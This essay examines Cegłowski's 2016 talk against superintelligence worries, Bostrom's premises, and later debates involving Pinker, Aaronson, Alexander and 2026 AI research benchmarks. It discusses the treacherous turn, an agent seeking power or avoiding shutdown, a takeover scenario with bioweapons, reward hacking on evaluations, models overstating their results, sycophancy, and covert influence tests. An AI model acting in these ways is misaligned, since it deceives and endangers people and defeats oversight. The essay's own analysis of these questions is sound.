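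Some of the objections are hard to reconcile. The roommate argument ends with an AI that uses its "powers of hyperpersuasion" only to get people to bring it brownies, but the Hawking's cat argument was that an AI might have no such powers. A critic may offer several independent reasons for doubt, any one of which might be enough, but these objections can't all be true of the same machine.

### "We can't build anything right"

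The oddest argument in the table is the one Cegłowski calls Slavic pessimism, because it supports the people he is criticising. He asks how engineers who can't secure a webcam are supposed to give a self-improving machine values that stay fixed through thousands of redesigns. He mentions Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as computer code, where someone exploited a design flaw to take tens of millions of dollars. Earlier he compares the search for a formal statement of human values to the failed early twentieth-century attempt to put all of mathematics on a strict logical foundation.

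This suggests that a superintelligence would probably have faulty goals, which is what Bostrom fears. Poor engineering would be reassuring only if it also prevented anyone from building a superintelligence. Ethereum is a bad example of that, because it worked well enough for people to trust it with their money even though it couldn't keep the money safe.

Gray largely accepted the point. He called it a good reason not to attempt anything that requires solving ethics perfectly on the first try, and said researchers should look for designs that tolerate mistakes, such as systems that have limited tasks and accept correction. Cegłowski's pessimism is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the problem will be easy to solve, but it is not a reason to think the problem doesn't exist.

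### How faithful is the talk to Bostrom?

Cegłowski correctly says that the paperclip maximiser kills people because they contain useful iron, not because it is evil. Other critics missed this important point. But he changes Bostrom's argument in three other respects.

Cegłowski adds sentience to Bostrom's argument, which does not need it. In his telling, the paperclip machine "becomes sentient", and so does the program that secretly prepares to attack humanity. Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn refers only to goals and strategy. The addition matters because several of Cegłowski's jokes depend on machines having feelings about their goals. He imagines that Google's advertising software, once sentient, would drive itself off a cliff, and he cites a cartoon robot that despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass butter.

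Cegłowski also writes that Bostrom presents an intelligence explosion as "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". The last words make the claim conditional, but it still overstates Bostrom's position, because his formula allows for improvement without an explosion. Bostrom is similarly guarded about goals. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that, on his account, a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals.

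The third change is that Cegłowski leaves out the argument for the orthogonality thesis. He introduces the thesis as something "AI alarmists believe in" and says he doesn't buy the argument at all. Bostrom had published the argument four years earlier and had answered an obvious objection to it. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to hold certain beliefs, about morality for instance, that would change what it wanted. Bostrom answers with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire.

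Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might even be so unlike a person that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at making plans.

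Cegłowski counters that complex minds are *likely* to have complex motivations. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible, but it still affects how worried people should be, since a machine that nobody is likely to build is not much of a threat. Bostrom had also addressed likelihood, writing that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The talk does not mention this argument.

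### What the belief does to people

In the second half, Cegłowski asks a different question: "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" He sets it up with a story about visitors from a UFO cult, whom he would turn away even if he couldn't refute them. He then describes how he thinks the belief does harm, under headings such as "Grandiosity", "Megalomania", "Comic Book Ethics" and "Religion 2.0".

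In the section "Grandiosity", Cegłowski quotes Bostrom on future happiness so vast that its tears of joy would fill the Earth's oceans every second. He calls this a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer. He argues that malaria and war seem trivial if trillions of future lives are at stake, and says people living under communism heard the same excuse for present misery. He calls multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism".

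This is a fair warning about multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, and with large enough numbers one can justify almost anything. But Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default outcome, not a tiny probability, and anyone who agrees has reason enough to worry about the people alive today.

Cegłowski calls the most original of these arguments "AI cosplay". Bostrom lists six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including strategising, social manipulation and hacking. Cegłowski says believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through the same list themselves. His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later became chief executive of OpenAI. Cegłowski compares such people to nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake the shadows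 they cast with their torches for a monster.

The tent comparison tries to debunk the fear by attributing it to the believers' own ambitions. The observation about power is separate, because someone who thought superintelligence was dangerous could still agree that ambitious people should not be racing to control it. Gray agreed that treating people as pawns is wrong, but he doubted that those who work on AI safety do it more than other programmers. He added that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by judging the temperament of Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped start the American bomb project.

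Cegłowski also shifts targets. His evidence against "AI alarmism" includes Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast who expects to live forever, and companies that want to record everyone's conversations as training data. But a person can fear superintelligence without wanting more surveillance. As with the Extropians, his mockery applies more to the enthusiasts than to Bostrom.

One heading in this half does concern the evidence. Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". He said MIRI tried to limit the problem by stating its ideas precisely enough that others could show if they were wrong.

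### Alchemy and cholera

Cegłowski ends with his own view, that students of the mind are where alchemists were in the seventeenth century. The alchemists were careful experimenters who correctly believed that matter consists of tiny particles, but their instruments weren't precise enough to show that a reaction's products weigh the same as its ingredients. They were also obsessed with mercury, which is chemically unremarkable and slowly poisoned them. Cegłowski compares mercury's effect on them to the effect of thought experiments about superintelligence.

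He then imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton. Newton would look up the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold, and find that scientists had done it. But the gold is radioactive, and the same knowledge lets people make a metal that can destroy a city with two handfuls. Cegłowski means that the truth about minds will be stranger than anyone now expects. But in his story the alchemists' wildest idea turned out to be possible, and the consequences were more dangerous than they had imagined. The analogy supports uncertainty about superintelligence much better than it supports dismissing the idea.

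The last part of the talk is about priorities. Cegłowski quotes a saying that if everyone contemplates the infinite instead of "fixing the drains", many people will die of cholera. The drains stand for surveillance, exploitation and carelessly built software. He returns to the bomb, imagining scientists so preoccupied with whether it would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons, though the real scientists worked on both problems.

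### The replies

Gray's main complaint about the second half is that its arguments would work equally well against a true belief. One can point out that a man is a clown whether he says that 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, but showing that his answer implies 0 = 1 works only if the answer is wrong. Gray therefore distrusts criticism based on how believers look, although he accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence until one has heard the person's reasons.

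He also listed five beliefs and said that giving up any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Three are that a machine can gain power without gaining benevolence, that more computing ability brings more power, and that self-improvement could feed on itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than years. These correspond to objections in the talk. The other two are that companies have strong incentives to build agents that pursue a set objective as far as they can, and that a general problem-solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it.

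The talk also prompted an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. The person who posted it there defended it as a case for caution. On this reading, Cegłowski wanted people to demand a great deal of evidence before reorganising their lives around a strange idea, and wasn't trying to show that Bostrom was wrong. The insults were part of his case for starting from a low probability. This charitable interpretation fits the talk's agnostic ending better than its title.

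Another commenter asked whether Cegłowski would have given the same talk with Bostrom in the audience and an hour to prepare a response. That test is a little harsh on a humorous lecture to web developers, but it does identify a real weakness. Cegłowski rarely mentions how Bostrom would answer an objection, even where, as with orthogonality, the answer was already in print. The same commenter noted that the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the atmosphere could burn, rather than just mocking the idea.

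### Ten years of recirculation

In December 2016 the novelist Cory Doctorow recommended the talk on the culture and technology blog Boing Boing. He called it an "expert puncturing" of the arguments and said that Bostrom's book "palms a lot of cards", meaning that its arguments rely on trickery, but he gave no example. His own explanation was that the very rich used the story of AI as a spiritual belief that made inequality seem natural and even beneficial. He reprinted the passage about tears of joy.

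In 2021 Roblog's author reported re-reading the talk "over and over again". In May 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, shared it with the comment "From 2016. Still accurate", and quoted only the lines that call the belief a religion.

On 1 June 2026, a user called thoughtpeddler posted the talk to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where it gathered 114 points within six hours. Some readers admired what Cegłowski had written about Altman, while others pointed out that cat owners get their cats into carriers all the time. Someone also resubmitted Gray's reply.

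Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* then recommended the talk to a new audience, without mentioning any replies to it or any developments in AI since 2016. It repeated the comparison with string theory, quoting the phrase "completely inaccessible to experiment" but leaving out the words that followed in Cegłowski's sentence, "given our current technology".

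## Do the objections to Bostrom's premises hold?

Boing Boing left out the words "given our current technology", which matter because some of Cegłowski's objections were claims about the computers of 2016. Others don't depend on the date, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued several of them at length. An objection can show that one of Bostrom's premises is false, make it less likely, or attack something Bostrom never claimed.

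### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Cegłowski suspected that people treat intelligence like the speed of a computer chip, as something a machine can simply have more of. He said human-level intelligence might instead be a trade-off, so that a much more intelligent mind would be worse off in some other way.

Pinker based this doubt on a theory of intelligence. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange published by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition, the same basketball tactic is intelligent if the player wants to win and stupid if he wants to lose. He argued that no physical system has complete knowledge of the laws of its world, so each works well only for certain goals in certain surroundings. He concluded that there are as many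 intelligences as goals and environments, and he expected better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. He described a computer that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. With sped-up versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen as well, and thousands of copies working together, ordinary people would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand the results and put them into practice. If thinking is a kind of computation, such machines are possible in principle, and whether anyone can build them is an engineering question.

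Pinker made three replies. First, Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including quantum physics and world politics, and a faster Einstein would only make the same mistakes sooner. Second, speed helps little in a search that grows exponentially, as the search for scientific theories must. For example, if each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets the searcher handle only about ten more bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Finally, he wrote that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because science needs experiments, and faster thinking does not speed up clinical trials or particle accelerators.

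Aaronson answered the argument about search well. The simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among possible theories, and the simulation adds speed to that talent. The argument about experiments is harder to answer, and Aaronson had conceded that his machine would wait a very long time, by its own clock, for each result. If three-quarters of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even instant thinking would shorten the project by only a quarter. This limit is severe in medicine and hardly exists in pure mathematics.

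The debate resumed a month later because Pinker defends the concept of *g*, or general intelligence, in human beings. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical summary of this pattern. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked why a machine could not have far more of whatever *g* measures. Pinker answered, in a reply printed in Aaronson (2022), *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that *g* only compares people with one another, like an overall pentathlon score. He argued that good swimmers are also better fencers on average, but the score doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could build a super-athlete by extrapolating it.

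Pinker also compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower and would recognise Superman on meeting him, but it does not follow that Superman could exist. Aaronson noticed that this was a new charge, that superintelligence is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, rather than incoherent, like a square circle. Pinker therefore needs a reason to think it impossible. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, but Pinker cited no comparable law about minds. Aaronson added that the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply had restricted the size of the human brain, so there is little reason to think the brain is near any physical limit.

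Aaronson also tried to explain why well-informed people disagreed so sharply, by comparing the dispute to early reactions to COVID-19. In February 2020, many serious people heard that the new virus might spread exponentially and looked for a flaw in the argument because the conclusion sounded absurd. In March they wished they had prepared earlier. He granted that this initial skepticism is often the better attitude, since many outbreaks die out. Pinker disliked the comparison because he denied that intelligence, unlike infections, can be counted.

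In autumn 2026 Pinker took up the argument again with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Pinker objected to a picture of intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to an AI with "perfect omniscience". Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument didn't depend on that picture. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will level off just below the human level.

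In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus showed that GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's doubt was mild ("Perhaps, though I doubt it"), and he had said in advance that better performance would not change his view of general intelligence. Pinker's failed prediction is therefore stronger evidence about language models than about his definition of general intelligence.

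Alexander also argues that general factors of ability are not unique to humans. He cites studies that found something like *g* in rats and primates, and others that compared many species and found that some are cleverer overall. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

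The comparison across AI generations is weaker evidence than it looks, because later models have had more computing power, data and training of nearly every kind. We would expect their abilities to rise together even if those abilities were largely unrelated. Pinker could accept the correlation and still say, as he did about the pentathlon, that it explains nothing. Skills that improved without special training are harder for him to explain. He also asked why anyone would care whether the best automated driver was a good babysitter, but companies have since found many customers for models that can do many different tasks.

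But general ability does not carry over evenly. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues that AI companies have too narrow an idea of intelligence. The commentator Richard Hanania suspects that years of arguing over IQ taught people to picture mice, humans and machines on a single scale.

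None of this refutes Bostrom's first premise. He defined superintelligence by what a system can do across many domains, so a large collection of separate mechanisms would qualify if it outperformed people at nearly everything. The definition doesn't require omniscience either. Pinker's objection does weaken the case for a very fast rise to superintelligence, because many mechanisms may need many separate improvements, some of which will have to wait for experiments.

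### Does intelligence bring power?

Hawking's cat illustrated Cegłowski's claim that an AI could act only by persuading people. That was a reasonable description of most programs in 2016.

People now give AI systems much of the access he thought they would lack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the announcement of a model released in September, reports that a tester had it move 680,000 lines of code from one system to another in less than a day. Anthropic also tests the model as an agent that operates a computer by itself. Such an agent can change files and run other programs without persuading anybody, because its user has already agreed to let it.

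Permission to do a job doesn't give a system power over the user who granted it, and the user can withdraw that permission. Whether people would have time to do so is a later question. The failed campaign against the emus shows that intelligence and tools don't guarantee control over an opponent that resists, although a better-planned campaign might have succeeded.

Another reason for Cegłowski's doubt was that a mind far above the human level might understand people no better than people understand cats. Language models make this less likely because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the same model, describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than the previous Opus model and slightly worse than Anthropic's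 Mythos 5.1. Real people might be harder to influence than those in the simulation.

Of these objections, the one about dependence on other people holds up best. Cegłowski said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip again. Unlike them, an AI with an internet connection can draw on the knowledge and tools of a whole civilisation, but it also needs that civilisation's power stations and chip factories, and the people who run them. It would therefore soon stop working if it killed everyone too early.

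Writers who fear extinction have noticed the difficulty. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the worst ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligence convinces people that it is safe, covers prairies and icecaps with its own factories and solar panels, and only then releases biological weapons. The story is at least consistent, because the AI has its own industry before it attacks. But the catastrophe now depends on several more things going right for the AI, and the forecast is a scenario rather than evidence that they would.

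Current systems also vary in how much help they could give with such an attack. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Anthropic says the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

Cegłowski's description of an AI with no way to act is out of date. His broader point, that intelligence is only one ingredient of power, weakens Bostrom's inference from superintelligence to a decisive advantage. It doesn't address the premises about whether a superintelligence could exist and what it would want.

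### What would a machine want?

Pinker complained in the 2022 debate that people imagine an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He argues that natural selection gave human beings a desire for status and power, along with curiosity and love of their children. Nobody selected computers for any of these, so he sees no reason to expect ambition to appear as they get better at solving problems. Whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power remains central to his case, and it is the first question Shermer (2026) lists in his notes to a podcast with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

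Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply a desire to dominate, and Bostrom agrees. But this doesn't answer Bostrom's premise of instrumental convergence, which concerns power as a means, whatever the system's final goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website running for a year. Spare servers would help, as would a password that lets the agent make repairs at night, and the agent can't do the job if someone switches it off. A good planner could notice all of this without caring about rank.

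Pinker has a better argument about goals. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser. He argued in 2022 that real intelligence balances several goals, whereas in the standard stories a machine pursues one absurdly general aim, such as curing cancer, and causes collateral damage. An engineer who wanted to cure cancer would also want the patients to survive, and would build the system accordingly.

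A machine with several goals is safer than a machine with one only if the right goals are among them and carry enough weight. A machine designed to make both paperclips and staples is no safer than one designed to make only paperclips. If its designers add human welfare as a goal, the outcome depends on how much weight welfare has against the other goals and on whether the machine's measure of welfare matches what people mean by the word. Pinker's argument makes a literal paperclip maximiser a less likely product, but it does not show that developers will balance the goals correctly.

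Pinker and Cegłowski also disagree with each other, so a critic cannot consistently use both of their arguments. Cegłowski expected complex minds to have complex motives, perhaps as part of what makes them intelligent. Pinker wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system, an idea he credited to Hume. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, for which Bostrom also appealed to Hume. If Pinker is right, Cegłowski's objection fails, because a brilliant planner could have a stupid goal that somebody gave it.

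Developers train a modern AI system rather than setting its goals directly, and the training adjusts billions of numbers whose individual effects are mostly impossible to interpret. El Louadi, whose 2025 paper reported no evidence for any stage of the argument from Good to Bostrom, describes this process and correctly points out that an opaque system is not necessarily a scheming one. But opacity also makes it harder to be sure that a system has only the goals its makers intended, and Pinker's comparison with ordinary engineering assumes that it does.

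El Louadi finds reassurance in sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. He sees this as excessive deference, the opposite of the cold pursuit of power that Bostrom predicts. Sycophancy is evidence against a lust for power, but it is also a small example of training that produced something developers did not want, a model that tells people what they want to hear rather than the truth. Training on human approval is a likely cause.

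Cegłowski rightly uses his idle roommate to show that an intelligent being may not bother to do much. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that pursue goals with some persistence. Companies, though, have much more reason to sell a system that finishes its tasks than an idle one. The objections about motive weaken the case for a single-minded machine, but they do not refute either of Bostrom's claims about goals.

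### Can AI improve AI?

Bostrom's scenario of a rapid rise in machine intelligence requires machines that build better machines, and in 2016 Cegłowski saw no way for that process to start. He said that a trained network had no part to tweak and could be improved only by retraining it on more data.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the complaint more sharply in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a response to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport called the appeal to self-improving AI a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that lets people avoid explaining how anyone would make a superintelligence. He imagined scientists at a bioethics conference laughing at a speaker who described the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without saying why anyone should expect to clone one.

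One of Newport's readers, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied that the comparison left something out. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the animal, and almost all of them agreed that it was possible, a talk about fences would be sensible. This is a good reason to prepare, but it isn't the explanation Newport asked for. Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, which is no longer true.

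AI companies would now say that a system can improve itself by doing the work that human AI researchers do, which is to write code, choose training data, run experiments and train a successor. It does not have to find the clever part of itself and operate on it, as in Cegłowski's joke about brain surgery. Retraining is the usual way to improve a system, so the objection that there is nothing to tweak does not address the premise. The premise depends on how much of the research AI can do, and whether each generation makes the next one easier to build.

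#### El Louadi's record of failure

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi gave a detailed sceptical answer, writing that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. He added that human researchers had thought of every major design advance since 2023, and that even when a model improved by competing against itself, people had decided what counted as improvement and what the model was allowed to change. After sixty years without an intelligence explosion, he argued, reasonable people should lower their estimate of the probability of near-term catastrophe.

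How far they should lower it depends on when they expected the explosion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion is possible, and an 80% chance that, if it is possible, it would have happened by now. Since it has not happened, she should lower her 50% to about 17%. But if she never expected an explosion until machines could do most of a researcher's work, its absence before then gives her no reason to change her 50%. El Louadi's record therefore counts heavily against people who predicted an early explosion, but much less against Bostrom, who thought his surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

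Two of his measurements are also weaker than they look. His main graph compares a smooth line of progress with the sudden upward curves he attributes to Good and Bostrom. He says he calculated the smooth line from the growth in computing power and a known law relating computing power to a model's errors. A line calculated this way could not show a speed-up caused by better research ideas, even if one had occurred.

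He also compares spending with results. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rising spending fits his view that progress is getting harder, but the shrinking gains add little support. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

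#### Designing experiments and inventing methods

Since then researchers have begun to measure how well AI does AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of the job, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They wrote eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested could only describe experiments in words. A second AI system, the same one for every model, wrote the code and reported the results, so that the test would not reward programming skill.

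They recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to attempt the problems under the same conditions. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. Everyone had 40 hours of use on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much of that time each side needed to reach the same score:

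compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the model needs

If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

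This result bears directly on Pinker's argument that experiments set the pace of science. Faster thinking would not make an experiment finish sooner, but better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. Pinker allowed for this when he wrote that strokes of genius can speed up discovery.

The same paper also reports a much less dramatic result, which ignores chip time and compares only final scores. By that measure, the models have doubled their performance relative to the experts about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The best models are rapidly getting quicker at reaching a score that a human expert can also reach, but their final scores are improving much more slowly relative to the experts'. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that progress may look greater than it is because they chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to score.

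They also put their trend into an existing model of AI progress. The model's probability of a runaway driven by research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the three-month doubling will continue and that the eight problems represent frontier research.

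Models did worse on a harder task set by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it, and they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives.

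According to the longer report by Owen (2026), that attempt came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention, and neither fully solved the task. The test covered only one method, and the standard was high because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked, which most presumably don't. Still, a system that could run AI research by itself would need to produce such good ideas fairly often.

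The two tests' results are compatible. TasteVal gave models a fixed problem and a score they could check after every experiment, and the best model used its time better than the experts did. InnovationEval required a new method, and the models did badly. Models also seem to have difficulty judging a plan before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. However, this test measures agreement with human taste, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

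Companies can also assess their own progress. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of development on its internal measures. Before the release, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Anthropic says outside testing supported its own conclusion. METR had ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

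Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these fast-improving capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In terms of Bostrom's formula, AI supplies a growing share of the effort that goes into improving AI, but nobody has shown that the difficulty of further improvement will stay low enough for the process to run away. El Louadi's central observation, that no system has sustained its own improvement without people, still weakens the case for an imminent explosion, but it does not refute the premise that one could happen.

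### Can anyone test the worry?

Cegłowski distrusted people who reach preposterous conclusions through a long chain of abstract reasoning. Pinker made the same complaint seven years later, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints. He called the discussion "unmoored" from psychology, the history of technology and "real AI", and accused participants of adding one dubious assumption to another. Researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, and human extinction would leave no one to learn from it. If no observation can bear on a belief, its supporters cannot discover that they are wrong.

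But researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems, including the important claim that an AI may end up with a goal its developers did not choose. Many models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever gets a high score. These would look much the same in ordinary use, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

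The difference can show when a model has a chance to raise its score by breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such cheating in their research tests and found some, most often training on data that models were supposed to use only for checking their work. They found none in the final submissions of the leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But an AI system based on Opus 5.5 did the checking, and people confirmed only the cases it flagged, so some cheating could have gone unnoticed.

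The result could have gone the other way, so this is a test of the idea that training can produce unintended goals. The design also helps with the difficulty that Bostrom's treacherous turn creates, where good behaviour is consistent with both a safe system and a dangerous one, because here the two possibilities would lead to different behaviour.

Anthropic runs a broader check, an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. The company reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results so far and oversteps the limits it is given much less often than other recent models.

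In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company adds in its products, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Obeying malicious users isn't evidence of ambition, but it is behavior the developers didn't want.

El Louadi thought such problems were ordinary engineering. He classed current difficulties with alignment as observable and highly tractable risks, and the misalignment of a superintelligence as a speculative one. He wrote that the rate of catastrophic failures had fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but gave no source. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the first kind of problem would turn into the second in a much more capable system. Falling failure rates in weak systems are some evidence that the methods work, but weaker evidence that they would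 work on systems that can recognise and avoid the tests.

Anthropic concluded in September that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was still low, but this is a company's judgement of its own products. METR's outside evaluation of Opus 5.5 neither confirms nor contradicts that conclusion, because METR's summary does not assess the model's alignment.

Critics can cite Anthropic's judgement, for what it is worth, against anyone who claims that current models are about to kill everybody. But a low risk would not prove that the models have safe goals, because a model may also be harmless because it lacks the ability to do harm. A more capable model would not necessarily be dangerous, but it would lose that source of safety, so researchers would need direct evidence about its goals.

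The objection that AI risk cannot be studied by experiment at all was largely right in 2016 but is wrong now. It still weakens confident predictions about superintelligence, whether alarming or reassuring, because the experiments test much less capable systems. An audit of Opus 5.5 can show how that model behaves in simulated situations, but not whether a system that outperformed its developers at nearly everything would let them correct it.

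## Does a resemblance to religion count against the belief?

Because experiments on existing AI systems can't show how a superintelligence would behave, many critics judge the fear of one by what it resembles, usually religion. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) asked in its headline whether the threat was "Just a Modern Religious Myth" and in its summary gave "real threats to humanity" as the alternative. But a belief can resemble a myth and still be true, so critics who rely on the comparison need a further argument that the resemblance counts against the belief.

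### "Religion 2.0"

In the "Religion 2.0" section of his 2016 talk, Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "a clever hack" because believers don't start with God but imagine building "an entity that is functionally identical with God", so even committed atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith. In his account, the machine they imagine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and it is kind if its programmers did their work properly and the Devil if they didn't. He added that believers feel they must act at once because the fate of the world is at stake, and that they need money.

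He also counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. It could invent medicine that keeps bodies young, or scan brains so that people live on inside a computer. It could recreate the dead from records and other people's memories. Finally, if the world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it might be willing to restore people from saved copies.

Other writers have added to the list. *Future of AI 5* (2016) calls the faith "Singularism" and says it has prophets and a Day of Judgment. The table compares these elements with what Bostrom's argument requires.

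| Religious element | Counterpart in beliefs about AI | Does Bostrom's argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| God or the Devil | A superintelligence | Yes, but it need not be all-knowing or all-powerful |
| Day of Judgment | An intelligence explosion | Partly: a fast rise makes the machine harder to stop, but it judges nobody |
| Eternal life | Minds copied into computers | No |
| Prophets | Well-known forecasters such as Kurzweil | No |
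| Urgency | Calls to prepare before anyone builds the machine | Only if preparation takes a long time or little time is left |
| Donations | Money for safety research | No |

Immortality is the most distinctively religious element, but the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on it. Someone could think uploading a mind is impossible and still fear a machine with the wrong goals.

### Andreessen's cult

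The investor Marc Andreessen aimed the charge at people more than ideas. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that AI risk had developed into a cult, which he placed in a long Western tradition of millenarian movements (Andreessen, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he nonetheless agreed AI would make crime easier, and that he wanted people to use AI for defence.

Andreessen used the charge to argue that people with such extreme beliefs should not decide the law. Lawmakers who agreed would still need to know whether the danger was real. He gave separate reasons for thinking it was not. He mocked the idea that machines will "spring to life and decide to murder the human race", and wrote that AI is owned and controlled by people, like any other technology. But whether people would keep control of a superintelligence is what the two sides disagree about. He also asked what observation could prove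 the fear wrong, which is a fair demand to make of any belief, whether or not its holders belong to a cult.

### Do people believe it on faith?

A more formal version of the comparison concerns the reasons people have for believing. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, considered beliefs about things that are momentous and that nobody can yet see. They recognised three views of when a person should hold such a belief:

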